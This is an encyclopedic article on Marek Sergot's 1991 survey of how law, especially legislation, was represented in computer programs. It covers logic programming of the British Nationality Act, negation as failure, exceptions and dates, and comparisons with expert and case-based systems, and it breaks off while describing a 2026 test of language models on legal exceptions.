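# Marek Sergot's "The Representation of Law in Computer Programs" (1991)

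## The chapter and the ideas it assumes

*The Representation of Law in Computer Programs* (1991), by Marek Sergot, surveys how researchers had put law, especially legislation, into computer programs, and the obstacles they faced. Sergot is a computer scientist at Imperial College London. The survey is the first chapter of Trevor Bench-Capon's *Knowledge-Based Systems and Legal Applications* (1991), a collection about programs that store knowledge, often as rules, and draw conclusions from it. Most of the other chapters come from one project, the Alvey-DHSS Demonstrator, in which British companies, universities and a government department tried out such programs on social security law.

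The survey is somewhat older than 1991, the date people cite for it. Robert Kowalski and Sergot cite a 1987 version in their article "The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving" (1990). Academic Press published the book in April 1991, although Sergot dates it 1990 in the list of publications that Imperial College London keeps online. Also in 1991, the Norwegian publisher Tano reprinted the chapter by itself, with the subtitle "A survey and comparison", as number 1/91 of the University of Oslo series CompLex. That edition has 99 pages, closer to the length of a short book than an ordinary chapter.

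The chapter appears to have no open copy, and later authors quote or report only a few of its points. Most of the arguments and worked examples here come from Sergot's long 1988 paper, "Representing Legislation as Logic Programs", whose full text is available.

### Sergot and the Demonstrator

Sergot belonged to the Logic Programming Group at Imperial College, which saw law as a leading application of its techniques. His first paper on the subject, "Prospects for Representing the Law as Logic Programs", appeared in 1982. "Query-the-user", a method by which a running program asks its user for facts it lacks, followed a year later. Sergot and Peter Hammond built the method into APES, a general-purpose program to which others could add the rules of their own subject. The group used APES to put much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into executable form. Barker, Jones and colleagues, in *The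 Scientific Contribution of Marek Sergot* (2012), call the resulting paper "hugely influential" in the study of artificial intelligence and law, though some warmth is to be expected in a volume in Sergot's honour. Sergot later turned to deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Readers of the survey should bear in mind that he was a leading practitioner of one of the approaches he compares.

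The Demonstrator instead came out of the Alvey Programme, which paid for joint research by firms and universities. Britain set up the programme in response to Japan's "Fifth Generation" programme, a national effort announced in 1981 to build computers that reason with knowledge. Some of the Alvey money went to "Large Demonstrators", meant to show that the new techniques could cope with practical problems. Charlie Portman, who led the British computer manufacturer ICL's part in the social security project, described the project in the company's *Technical Journal* (ICL 1987). Work began in April 1984 and was due to last five years, with 35 staff from ICL, the software firm Logica, the universities of Lancaster and Surrey, Imperial College, and the Department of Health and Social Security (DHSS).

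The partners planned four systems: one to help the officials who draft benefit rules, one to tell members of the public what they might claim, one to take them through the claim form, and one to support the local officer who assesses the claim. An early pilot for the drafters searched the legislation for "traps", in which a claimant who picks the more attractive benefit at the start cannot get a higher one later.

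Benefit law posed many difficulties. In *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* (1987), Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues describe the legislation on Supplementary Benefit, a payment to people whose resources fell short of their needs. It consisted of a 1976 Act and ten sets of regulations, about 600 pages in all. The clerks who applied it had no formal legal training and worked from an official manual of about the same length. Because the department amended the manual separately from the law, nobody could guarantee that the two agreed. In April 1986, the Imperial group, which included Sergot, began to translate into logic the part of this legislation that decides who is entitled to benefit.

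### Legislation, case law and legal expert systems

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) starts from a division of law into legislation and case law. Legislation is written law, consisting of the statutes that a parliament enacts and the regulations that ministers make under them. Case law is the law that courts make by deciding particular disputes.

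Legislation and case law reach a programmer in very different forms. Legislation is a fixed text, and much of it consists of definitions, which set out the conditions under which a person is, for example, a citizen or entitled to a pension. A court's decision deals with one set of facts, and later lawyers have to work out what rule it supports and whether the facts of their own case are close enough for it to apply. The two kinds of law also mix, because courts settle the meaning of words that a statute leaves undefined. The Nationality Act appealed to Sergot and colleagues partly because it had no case law yet when they first programmed it in the summer of 1983. DHSS officers, by contrast, often had to follow earlier decisions, and two of the Demonstrator's pilots were "browsers" that let an officer narrow a large collection of past cases to a few relevant ones.

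A legal expert system is a program that applies legal knowledge to the facts of a case and explains its answer. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, contrast law with fault diagnosis, where a correct answer may be enough. A legal answer must also rest on the right grounds, and people must be able to see that it does, so the explanation is necessary.

The knowledge in such a system can come from several sources. Hammond had earlier built a Supplementary Benefit system from one expert's knowledge of the legislation and of how he applied it in practice. Within the Demonstrator, the team working on claims assessment started from the clerks' manual, and the team working on advice to claimants started from advice workers' handbooks. The Imperial group started from the Act and the regulations. A program based on an expert, a manual or a handbook reproduces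 somebody's practice, which may be quicker and more useful day to day, but may also carry over any mistakes in its source.

### A logic program at work

A logic program is a set of rules of the form "A if B and C", from which a computer derives answers to questions. Here are two rules for an invented benefit, the winter allowance:

```
x is entitled to a winter allowance
    if x pays for the heating of a home
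    and x has a low income

x has a low income
    if x has a weekly income of y pounds
    and y is less than 120
```

The letters are variables, with x standing for any person and y for any amount. Suppose an official wants to know whether Ada is entitled to the allowance. The computer looks for a rule whose conclusion fits the question, finds the first rule, and substitutes Ada for x. It then replaces the original question with two smaller ones: whether Ada pays for heating a home, and whether she has a low income.

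No rule has a conclusion about paying for heating, so the computer must find that fact in its records or ask the official, who answers yes. The second rule defines low income, so instead of asking whether Ada has a low income, the computer asks for her weekly income, and the official types 95. Since 95 is less than 120, Ada has a low income. Both conditions of the first rule hold, so the computer concludes that she is entitled. If the official asks why, the computer can display the steps it took: Ada is entitled because she pays for heating and has a low income, and her income is low because 95 is less than 120.

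The Nationality Act program worked backwards, from a conclusion to the facts that would support it. It replaced each concept that the Act defines with the concepts in its definition, until only undefined ones remained.

Logicians call a rule of this kind a definite Horn clause. Sergot and colleagues give its general form as

A if B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ

where A is the single conclusion and the Bs are the conditions. There may be any number of conditions, including none, in which case the clause simply states a fact, such as "Ada pays for the heating of a home". Alternatives take separate rules. If the law also counted everyone on a certain pension as having a low income, a third rule with the same conclusion would provide for it, and the first two could stay as they were. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, runs a set of such clauses directly as a program.

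Statutes often use "unless" and "except", but a definite Horn clause cannot contain negated conditions. Sergot and colleagues found that they could not represent legislation naturally without negation, so they used what they called extended Horn clause logic. An extended Horn clause still has one definite conclusion and any number of conditions, but some of the conditions may be negative. If the winter allowance excluded residents of care homes, the first rule would gain the line "and not [x lives in a care home]".

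Prolog handles such a line by negation as failure, which means it concludes that Ada does not live in a care home once every way of proving that she does has failed. This is harmless if the records are complete, but if they are not, Ada may get an allowance she is not entitled to.

### Stating the law and programming the decision

A programmer could instead have written the original winter allowance as a series of steps. The program would first ask for the claimant's weekly income and, if it was 120 pounds or more, refuse the allowance and stop. Otherwise it would ask whether the claimant pays to heat a home, and grant or refuse the allowance accordingly.

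An official would get the same decisions from this program as from the two rules. But the rules state what the law is, while the program lists steps to follow. The program has no concept of "low income", only a number at which it branches. The programmer also chose the order of the questions, since nothing in the law puts income before heating. Computer scientists call the style of the rules declarative and that of the program procedural or imperative. B. J. Procter and C. J. Skelton, writing in ICL's journal, liken an imperative program to a "recipe", in which the method of solving a problem is mixed up with the way a particular kind of machine carries it out.

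*A Critical Review of the Attempts to Represent the Law* (Ponnu, 1996) cites Sergot's survey on step-by-step programs, once for the observation that they prompt the user for information until they have enough for their analysis, and once for the criticism that algorithms lack transparency. The example above shows why somebody might make this criticism, because a lawyer who wanted to check the steps against the statute would first have to reconstruct the definition of low income from the branches.

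Bench-Capon and Coenen quote Sergot as saying that a declarative representation is meant to contain "some chosen unambiguous interpretation of the selected legal sources". This is a modest aim, since a legal text may have more than one reading and a logic program contains the one its makers chose. The program is easier to inspect than a step-by-step procedure, but it has no more authority than their choice of reading.

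The practical attraction for the Demonstrator's partners was that programs would be easier to change. Portman complained that ordinary large data-processing systems were almost impossible to alter quickly without introducing errors, which made it hard for the DHSS to bring in new rules. If the law were kept in a separate store of knowledge, programmers could amend it without changing the rest of the software. The gain is negligible for a benefit with two rules, but it could be large for 600 pages of rules under constant amendment.

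Separation also lets one set of rules do several jobs, whereas a fixed series of questions would have to be rewritten for each. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that a system for advising the public might do better to reason forwards, starting from what is known about a person and looking for everything that follows. Given Ada's income and heating bills, it would report the winter allowance without being asked. They also describe a system that leaves the assessment to the clerk and looks "over the shoulder", treating the rules as constraints on the clerk's record of the claim. If the clerk refused Ada while recording an income of 95 pounds and a heating bill in her name, the system would flag the conflict and let the clerk resolve it.

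The Imperial group knew that the separation was never perfect. When Sergot and colleagues ran the Nationality Act in APES, the quality of the dialogue with the user depended on the order of the rules and of the conditions within them, though order doesn't affect their logical meaning. Bench-Capon and colleagues call the neutral formalisation, one that serves every use equally, an "idealisation". On top of the legislation, a clerk's system needs office procedures and local guidelines, while an adviser's needs some idea of the department's current attitude and of which claims have succeeded before. They accept that these additions might in practice make the two systems differ so much from the shared core that it would have been as well to build two formalisations from the start.

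## Choosing how to represent the law

By 1990, researchers had tried several ways of representing the law in computer programs. Some built a logic program from the text of a statute. Others programmed the law as a series of steps, organised legal documents by concept, recorded how an expert applied the law, or compared new disputes with old ones. The choice affects how far people can rely on the answers and how much work it takes to update the program when the law is amended.

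| What the program contains | Source of its authority | How a user can justify an answer | Work when the law changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A series of steps or a flowchart | The programmer's reading of the statute | By listing the questions and replies that led to it | Redraw every branch that the change affects |
| An index of legal concepts | The documents it finds | By citing those documents | Index the new documents and revise the concepts |
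| An expert's rules | The expert's standing | By showing which of the expert's rules applied | Ask the expert what follows from the change |
| Past cases | The courts that decided them | By citing similar cases | Add new decisions and check whether old ones still count |
| A statute written in logic | The statute, as its translators read it | By a proof that leads back to provisions of the statute | Replace the rules for the amended provisions |

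Ponnu's review groups the systems of the period in much the same way and may draw heavily on Sergot's survey. It repeats, without credit, the phrase about a "chosen unambiguous interpretation" that Bench-Capon and Coenen quote from the survey. But Ponnu credits the survey only with the two remarks on step-by-step programs, and the 1988 paper with the view that much legislation consists of definitions. So it is safest to treat the grouping and the judgments of particular systems as Ponnu's own.

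### Procedures and indexes

Robert Hellawell published three programs on tax law between 1980 and 1982, all written in the general-purpose language BASIC. One of them, CORPTAX, dealt with stock redemptions, in which a company buys back its own shares. Hellawell admitted that the hard part was breaking the legislation down finely enough. The programmer has to foresee every answer to every question and provide a branch for each combination. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, though many may lead to the same result.

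The DataLex project of Graham Greenleaf and colleagues (1987) gave authors a tool for this work. Authors drew up "decision nets", sets of linked modules that the user's replies activated, and the tool translated the nets into a C program. The project made heavy use of flowcharts, which can also help people working without a computer. William Twining and David Miers had recommended them for understanding complex statutes.

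Ponnu objects that a step-by-step program fixes one interpretation of the legislation. A logic program also fixes one interpretation, but a reader can find it more easily.

Lawyers searched document databases such as LEXIS and WESTLAW by combining keywords, and could miss a relevant document that used other words. Carole Hafner (1981) therefore built a model of the concepts in 200 subsections on cheques and similar instruments from the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of American business law. The system could find a provision that shared no words with the query. For example, a lawyer asking about a "bounced" cheque might reach a rule on "dishonour". Hafner warned that such models took a massive amount of work to build.

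A pure retrieval system hardly raises the question of authority, because its users read the law and draw their own conclusions. Two other projects that Ponnu puts under this heading went further than retrieval. CCLIPS covered the contract sections of Louisiana's Civil Code, which its builders rewrote as rules about a set of abstract objects and actions. They mainly wanted to clarify the code's structure and improve retrieval, but the system could also apply the rules to the facts of a case. ESPLEX, from Florence, combined rules for the legislation on farm tenancies with a model of the general legal concepts needed to understand that legislation. Its builders wrote it in Prolog, so it could equally count as a logic program.

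### Rules from an expert

Other builders drew their rules from experts who use the law. LDS, by Mark Peterson and Donald Waterman (1985), dealt with claims for harm caused by defective products. It worked out whether the defendant was liable and then what sum all parties would accept as a settlement. Robert Michaelsen's TAXADVISOR (1984) helped lawyers plan their clients' taxes.

Ponnu thinks that these two systems came closer than most to how lawyers actually reason. They also suited their tasks, because statutes don't specify what sum will settle a claim out of court or which tax plan suits a client. Practice is the best source for such questions, but not for whether somebody has a legal right.

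Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, illustrates this with an imaginary program for deciding who is a citizen. Immigration officials see many people and their passports, and may become very good at guessing nationality from accent, dress and bearing. A programmer could turn their hunches into rules. However accurate the program was, nobody could use it to apply the law, because accent and dress are legally irrelevant to citizenship and cannot support a legal argument about it.

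Real experts' rules are better than this, since they mostly come from reading statutes and cases. But the expert has usually merged and reworked these sources, so even a defensible rule may have no clear link to a particular section. When Parliament amends a section, somebody then has to work out which rules to change.

Peter Hammond's Supplementary Benefit system shows how quickly this approach can produce results. According to Sergot's 1988 paper, Hammond had about 50 rules after two days' work with the expert, enough for some 60% of claimants. After two more days he had 70 rules, which covered about 90%. The system grew to over 200 rules, with about one man-month of work. The 130 or more rules added after the first four days could therefore cover at most the remaining 10% or so of claimants.

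The routine cases were easy because most claimants are in similar circumstances, and an official who sees them every day can readily state the few rules that apply. The remaining claims depend on provisions that each affect few people, and an official may have rarely used some of these provisions and never encountered others. As Bench-Capon notes, an expert's opinion reflects the cases that expert has seen, whereas legislation aims to cover all cases, however rare.

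The figures also measure how many claimants the rules covered, not how many they decided correctly. If such a system refuses a claim and the claimant appeals, the tribunal has to decide what the Act and regulations provide. The fact that an experienced official would have refused the claim may explain the decision but cannot justify it, because Parliament gave the official a duty to apply the rules and no power to make them.

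### Reasoning from cases

Researchers studying harder disputes turned to court decisions. In the 1970s Thorne McCarty developed TAXMAN, a program about American corporate tax. McCarty was interested in landmark decisions, in which judges had to extend the law to new circumstances. The early versions of TAXMAN showed the limits of simple rules, and McCarty concluded that a legal program needs a conceptual model of its subject, to supply "a language in which we can describe legal cases". For corporate tax, this means representing companies, shares and transactions, as well as the legal labels that a statute attaches to them.

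HYPO, by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley (1987), dealt with trade secrets. Its library described past cases by "dimensions", groups of facts that tend to strengthen or weaken a claim. A typical dimension was how many outsiders the owner had told about the secret. The user entered the facts of a new dispute, and the system worked out which dimensions applied and retrieved the cases that shared the most of them. It then outlined an argument, with cases for and against a particular decision. It refined this outline with invented variations on the facts and left the decision to the user.

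Ponnu prefers this approach to the others in one respect, because it accounts for the fact that lawyers argue against each other. But counting shared dimensions is a crude measure of similarity. Lawyers may find a case with one fact in common more convincing than a case with many, and HYPO's builders recognised that dimensions do not act independently.

Cases carry legal authority, unlike an official's opinion. But an argument with cases on both sides is more useful to a lawyer preparing for court than to a clerk who must quickly decide whether to pay a benefit. Updating the library also takes legal judgement, because somebody has to describe each new decision in terms of the dimensions, and add a dimension if the court relied on something new.

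### The case for logic

In the 1988 paper, Sergot argues for logic on the grounds that users can check the program's assumptions, which the rules make explicit, and the proof that comes with each answer. An answer is therefore as accurate as the rules and facts behind it.

If the program in the earlier example wrongly grants Ada a winter allowance, either a rule misstates the law or the facts about her are wrong or incomplete. The proof narrows the search for the error to a few rules and facts. A user of a step-by-step program may have only a list of replies to work from.

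A proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formalisation. A person who knows the law still has to compare the formalisation with the statute. Hammond's system was also a logic program and could show how its conclusions followed from the expert's rules, so proofs alone are not a reason to choose legislation over expertise as a source. If the rules come from the statute, however, a claimant or a tribunal can trace each step of the proof to a provision with legal force.

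Bench-Capon adds that translating legislation is easier than getting knowledge from an expert. But the hoped-for benefits, easier amendment and one set of rules for many tasks, depend on a completely faithful translation, which Bench-Capon concedes nobody achieved in practice. For instance, if one rule combines several sections, an amendment to any of them means rewriting the rule. Three years later, Bench-Capon and Coenen were still calling for experiments to test whether faithful translation brings the claimed benefits. Their own project had given encouraging results, but they accepted that a single case proves little.

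### How the systems fared in use

The legal expert systems in use by 1989 were simpler than those researchers recommended. Bench-Capon describes two of them. Both used commercial software that offered only propositional logic, which combines whole statements with "and", "or" and "not" and has no variables like the x in "x is entitled to a winter allowance". Neither followed the structure of the legislation closely.

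The Retirement Pension Forecast and Advice system, or RPFA, helped clerks at the Department of Social Security tell people by letter whether they could expect a state pension and how much it would be. The answer depended on a person's jobs, contributions, marriages, children and time abroad. A married woman could sometimes use her husband's contributions in place of her own. Doing this work by hand was slow and expensive, and the advice was often inaccurate. The law was rarely in doubt, but it had many interacting rules, and clerks tended to overlook the ones that seldom applied.

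RPFA handled these routine cases with rules that experts had derived mostly from the statute. The department left people who had worked abroad out of the system, and staff handled their cases individually. With more than 300,000 cases a year, the system paid back its development cost in less than a year of use.

This was a success for automation, but only weak evidence for any particular way of representing the law. Bench-Capon says the department could have built RPFA in a conventional programming language. It chose expert system software because that was quicker and seemed easier to maintain.

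The Latent Damage System, by Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind (1988), served a much smaller group of users. It advised lawyers on the Latent Damage Act 1986, which sets time limits for negligence claims when the damage comes to light late. The lawyers were expected to know the law of negligence and answer the difficult questions themselves, while the system worked out what followed. Susskind, assessing his own system, estimated that a competent lawyer would need five to ten hours to understand the Act but could solve a problem with the system in five to ten minutes. Capper, an acknowledged expert who had supplied the system's legal knowledge, was sometimes surprised by its answers but on reflection thought them right, which suggests that even an expert may not see everything that follows from a set of rules.

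Bench-Capon attributes the gap between research and practice to the two groups looking at different cases. Researchers liked disputes in which the law was unclear, but most legal decisions in areas such as benefits and tax are routine, and staff without legal qualifications often make them. Simple rules can support these staff, as long as somebody notices when a case is not routine. That was easy for RPFA, because a clerk could see whether a person had worked abroad. In other fields it may take vigilance and some expertise, and a system that covers 90% of claimants is risky if nobody can tell who the other 10% are.

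Many research systems never got as far as RPFA. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Philip Leith, a long-standing critic, recalls that the Latent Damage System became publicly accessible but many others were never available for public testing. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, points out that the most famous logic program on law, the formalisation of the British Nationality Act, was never meant for everyday use. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Introducing the Logic and Law Corner* (2007), judge that its success was "not readily transferable", because the Act was new and raised few questions of interpretation. Attempts to build on it ran into exceptions, conflicting rules and vague terms, and researchers became more interested in reasoning from cases and modelling arguments.

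Barker and colleagues say that Sergot's work on law later inspired "some successful knowledge-based systems", and cite an article by Surendra Dayal and Peter Johnson (2000) on Australian public administration. They give no figures, and systems inspired by his work may not have used the same technique.

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) judge logic programming more harshly in *Catala*, which introduces a programming language designed for legislation. They write that the approach "never took hold in the industry" or in the large organisations that run legal expert systems, and attribute this to the difficulty of turning law into code and the social distance between lawyers and programmers.

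In 2021 the French state was instead still computing income tax with a system designed in 1990. It had 80,000 lines in a language that the administration had invented for itself and 6,000 in C, and only the handful of experts who maintained it could check it. Merigoux and colleagues also interviewed lawyers and programmers in a French administration about how they turned statutes into programs. The lawyers wrote a detailed specification in ordinary French, and the programmers worked from it, often without looking at the statute. When the specification was ambiguous, they spent hours on the phone. Like the DHSS manual, such a specification can come to differ from the law.

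Catala revives the idea of keeping a program close to the statute, with each paragraph of law next to the code that represents it. Merigoux and colleagues used it to encode the rules for French family benefits in about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. When they compared their program with the official benefits calculator's code, they found that the calculator wrongly applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories. The provision for these families, like the later rules in Hammond's system, affected few people and was easy to miss.

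Close translation is slow, though. Four two-hour sessions with specialist lawyers covered about 15% of one notoriously difficult section of the American tax code. It also relies on lawyers being able to check the code, and there is little evidence that they can. Merigoux and colleagues showed part of their translation of the same section to 18 French law students with no programming experience, after changing "at most" to "at least" in one comparison. Seven of the students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but five of those seven had missed the error, which could reverse a taxpayer's result. Merigoux and colleagues call this "very encouraging" after a two-hour introduction, and the students did not know American tax law.

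## Writing a statute as rules, with its exceptions and dates

Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act program from the top down, the same order in which it runs. They started with the rule for whether a person is a British citizen and then defined the concepts that rule used, so they did not have to draw up a vocabulary for the whole Act first.

### From the question to the rules

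Section 1(1) covers people born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force on 1 January 1983. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In slightly simplified form, the rules are:

```
x acquires citizenship on date y under section 1(1)
    if x was born in the United Kingdom on date y
    and y is 1 January 1983 or later
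    and z is a parent of x
    and z qualifies on date y

z qualifies on date y
    if z is a British citizen on date y

z qualifies on date y
    if z is settled in the United Kingdom on date y
```

The next task is to define "settled", using section 50. Until then, the programmers can test the upper rules by answering questions about settlement themselves. If they had worked from the bottom up, they would have had to decide at the outset how to treat the earlier Immigration Act 1971, and whether to define terms such as "newborn infant".

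Sergot and colleagues show a session in which the user wants to know whether Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts the user for Peter's date of birth, whether he died before the date in question, whether he was born in the United Kingdom, and then who his father is. At this last prompt the user types "why", and the program displays the rules it is applying: a father is a parent, and Peter would have acquired citizenship at birth if he had a qualifying parent.

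The user names William, born in 1952. The program checks several ways William could be a citizen, asking whether he was abandoned as a baby or adopted. It finally asks whether, on 31 December 1982, he was a "citizen of the U.K. and Colonies" with the right to live in Britain. He was, so he became a British citizen under section 11(1) when the Act came into force. After checking that Peter has not lost his citizenship, the program confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). If the user types "how", it shows the rule it used and the conditions that were met, and the user can ask the same about each condition.

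Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. By December, a fairly self-contained part on acquiring citizenship, with about 150 rules, was running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules.

The rules above are a revision of a version that concluded only that x is a British citizen. Section 1(3) gives certain rights to people who are not citizens under subsections (1) or (2), so the conclusion had to include the section and the date. Section 47 caused more trouble. Under the Act a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry later. A man could therefore become a "parent" on a particular date, so the group had to change every rule that mentioned parents.

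Sergot's 1988 paper describes how the group misread section 2(1), which gives citizenship to some children born abroad if a parent is a citizen "otherwise than by descent". They misinterpreted "by descent" in their first rule and found the mistake only when they reached section 14, which defines the term, so they could not safely formalise a section in isolation. Sergot and colleagues write that once there were hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was easy.

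The rules are built from predicates, which are phrases such as "z is a parent of x". Some predicates were long. For example, one condition in the rule for section 11(1) of the British Nationality Act 1981 was that a person had the right of abode in the United Kingdom under the Immigration Act 1971 as then in force. Thorne McCarty, whose own program represented companies, shares and transactions separately, objected to long undivided predicates. The computer treats such a phrase as a single symbol, so it can't use the words inside it to draw further conclusions.

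Bench-Capon and colleagues, who included Sergot, replied that programmers should divide a phrase only if the parts will be useful. They discuss a benefit rule for claimants "regularly and substantially engaged in caring for a severely disabled person". If no other rule mentions severe disability, splitting the phrase gains nothing. Keeping it whole also lets different systems define it differently. A benefits clerk could check whether the disabled person was entitled to Attendance Allowance, while an adviser might have no access to that record. But Bench-Capon and colleagues accept that some representation of the subject is essential. A program would normally need to include, for instance, the fact that a severely disabled person cannot be caring for another, and it cannot derive this from an undivided phrase.

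### Exceptions and missing facts

Section 11(1), which made William a citizen, has an exception in subsection (2). It prevents some people from becoming citizens in this way unless they meet a further requirement. The group added the line "and not [x is prevented by section 11(2)]" to the rule for section 11(1), and wrote a separate rule for who is prevented. That second rule has its own negated condition, which excludes people who meet the further requirement. Exceptions can be nested in this way to whatever depth the statute requires.

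Under negation as failure, the program concludes that section 11(2) does not stop William from becoming a citizen unless it can prove otherwise. This is justified if the closed-world assumption holds, meaning that anything not known to be true is false. The assumption suits many exceptions, because it is natural to treat people as covered by the general rule until somebody shows that an exception applies.

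The assumption is unsafe when facts are missing, as with Ada and the care home, or when rules are missing. If another law offers a route to citizenship, the program's failure to find one in the 1981 Act does not prove that somebody is not a citizen. Sergot and colleagues point out that finding every legal provision that might bear on a case is notoriously difficult. The alternative is ordinary negation, which requires positive proof that the person is not a citizen. However, programs that could reason with it in full were much less efficient.

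The choice can determine whether an abandoned baby gets citizenship. Under section 1(2), the law treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". A programmer might write the condition about parents as "not [x was not born to a qualifying parent]" and use negation as failure for both "nots". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either qualified, so it concludes that neither did. It then refuses citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's purpose.

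The inner "not" must mean that someone has positively shown that the parents did not qualify. To prove this from the Act, the program would have to rule out every way in which each parent might have been a citizen or settled, and the group found that there were too many. Instead, once the user has identified both parents, the program asks about their status.

Suppose the parents are later found, and neither was a citizen or settled. When the user adds this fact, the program withdraws its conclusion that the child is a citizen. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner therefore objected to using logic for law, where a new fact can overturn a conclusion. Thomas Gordon argued similarly that lawyers draw a conclusion from a general rule and drop it when they find an exception.

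The objection holds against definite Horn clauses, but not against clauses extended with negation as failure, as the example of the abandoned baby shows. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991) answer it differently in *Hierarchical formalizations*. They argue that officials and courts should decide only when they have all the facts, or when the law provides a way to proceed without them. New evidence then means a new set of facts, from which a different conclusion can logically follow.

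The program can apply an exception only if it knows the fact that triggers it. If an abandoned baby's parents are found later, withdrawing the earlier conclusion does not settle what should happen to the child. The Act has no provision for this case, and Sergot and colleagues think its drafters had not foreseen it.

### Exceptions stated elsewhere

Drafters often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions or modifications in another. Sergot's 1988 paper discusses this problem using section 16 of the Income and Corporation Taxes Act 1970, and Routen and Bench-Capon use the Housing Act 1985. Section 79(1) of the Housing Act makes a tenancy "secure", which gives the tenant greater rights, if it meets certain conditions about the landlord and the tenant. Section 79(2) makes this subject to exceptions in a schedule and four other sections. One exception excludes long tenancies.

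A programmer could add "and not [it is a long tenancy]" to the main rule, with a similar condition for every other exception. The rule would be logically correct but very long, and it would no longer match any one section. Gordon also complained that a program with such rules has to ask about every exception before it can answer. An advice system for Supplementary Benefit would have to ask ordinary claimants whether they were refugees or share fishermen.

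Modifications can be just as awkward. Supplementary Benefit law treated some people as blind for six months after they regained their sight. If a programmer added a rule that such people are blind, the program could prove that they both can and cannot see. Bench-Capon and colleagues suggested defining a second concept, blindness for the purposes of the Act, and using it in place of the ordinary one throughout. The Nationality Act refers to people who would have become citizens if they had not died. Sergot and colleagues had to write out a second set of rules for these people, a repetition that the drafter's phrase had avoided.

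These difficulties led to a debate about isomorphism, a close correspondence between the parts of a formalisation and the parts of the legal text. Bench-Capon and Coenen allow one provision to be split into several rules, but not several provisions to be combined in one rule. Their main reason is that such a program is easier to amend. They were developing a system for compensation claims against British Coal, and the company's figures suggested up to 100 changes a year from new judgments, regulations, policies and other developments.

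A close correspondence also makes checking easier, because an expert can compare the program with the law one section at a time, and it lets a team divide the work by section. Two of the three developers on the British Coal project had never built a legal computer system, yet the team produced its pilot in six man-months.

Sergot objected that repeated amendment can leave legislation so muddled that it no longer reflects the structure of its subject, and that a faithful formalisation would copy the muddle. Bench-Capon and Coenen reply that Parliament will go on amending the existing text, and that the experts who check the program know that text rather than a programmer's tidier version. This is a good answer for a large system that has to last for years, though Bench-Capon and Coenen accept that other systems may not need such thorough work.

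Routen and Bench-Capon also favour keeping rules and exceptions apart. They would leave the rule for section 79(1) alone and add a separate statement that it is subject to the schedule. They acknowledge that an ordinary Prolog program could not apply this statement, because it is about a rule rather than a tenancy. They therefore sketch an interpreter, a program that runs the rules and looks for exceptions before it accepts a conclusion.

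The result is no longer a simple logic program. They had to label each exception with the conclusions it can block to make the interpreter work, which they admit has no logical justification. They call the practical difficulties of developing a satisfactory version "formidable". Their interpreter also checks every exception, so it would still ask about share fishermen, although a more selective one could use the same rules.

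### Dates and lasting status

The rules for citizenship also have to account for time. Sergot and colleagues made dates arguments of their predicates, so the computer fills them in as it does people's names. Another rule carries a person's status forward, so that somebody is a citizen on a given date if they are alive on that date, acquired citizenship on or before it and have not ceased to be a citizen in between. The last condition relies on negation as failure. The group sometimes had to supply a date that the Act leaves out. For example, they assumed that an abandoned baby becomes a citizen on the day somebody finds it, since nobody may know when it was born.

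The event calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot published in 1986, applies this idea to any status that events can start or end. Its central rule is roughly this:

```
status s holds at time t
    if event e starts s
    and e happens before t
    and not [some event ends s between e and t]
```

Suppose the programmer adds that losing a job starts unemployment and taking one ends it. Ada loses her job on 1 March. If someone asks whether she is unemployed on 1 May, the computer finds no record that she took a job between those dates, so it concludes that she is. If an official then records that she started work on 10 April, the computer withdraws that conclusion but still concludes that she was unemployed on 1 April.

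The Nationality Act program did not need such general machinery, but the Supplementary Benefit legislation was harder to represent. Bench-Capon and colleagues found that many of its rules depended on how long something had lasted. For instance, a claimant might get a higher long-term rate only after more than a year of continuous entitlement. The regulations also defined "continuous" in their own ways. Two hospital stays separated by no more than 28 days counted as one stay with their lengths added together, so somebody who spent 20 days in hospital, ten at home and 15 in hospital again counted as a patient for 35 continuous days.

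A decision could also change someone's entitlement for an earlier period. If an official refuses John benefit for March and he wins an appeal in June, he was entitled in March, although nobody could have known this in April. A program has to distinguish when John was entitled from when officials came to believe that he was. The group thought the event calculus would need further development to handle this, and at first they used simpler, special-purpose versions of it.

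The rules on entitlement took up about 120 pages. Two people with no previous experience turned them into some 450 clauses in around two months, and the group estimated that these covered 90% of the relevant law. The group called such statistics "largely meaningless", partly because the legislation happened to divide into parts that people could work on separately. They had also skipped some hard problems and might have missed others because they lacked expert guidance.

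Because of the scale, cross-references were a much bigger problem than in the Nationality Act. For example, the definition of full-time work had an exception for self-employed people that referred back to the definition. A direct translation made the program loop. When the group removed the loop, the exception applied to nobody. They eventually had to give the same phrase two meanings in different places, and could not be sure they had found every problem of this kind.

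### Language models and chains of exceptions

Language models can now read a statute and answer questions about it directly, which might make it unnecessary to translate the statute into rules. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested how well such models follow chains of exceptions. They work for Aethis, which makes the rule engine they compared the models with.

The team wrote 225 scenarios: 99 about two real requirements for becoming a British citizen, 68 about an invented law on spacecraft crews and 58 about an invented construction insurance policy. They tested eight models, though not every model on every set. Each model received the legal text and the facts and had to decide whether the person qualified or the policy covered the claim. The engine received the same facts and applied rules the team had fixed beforehand.

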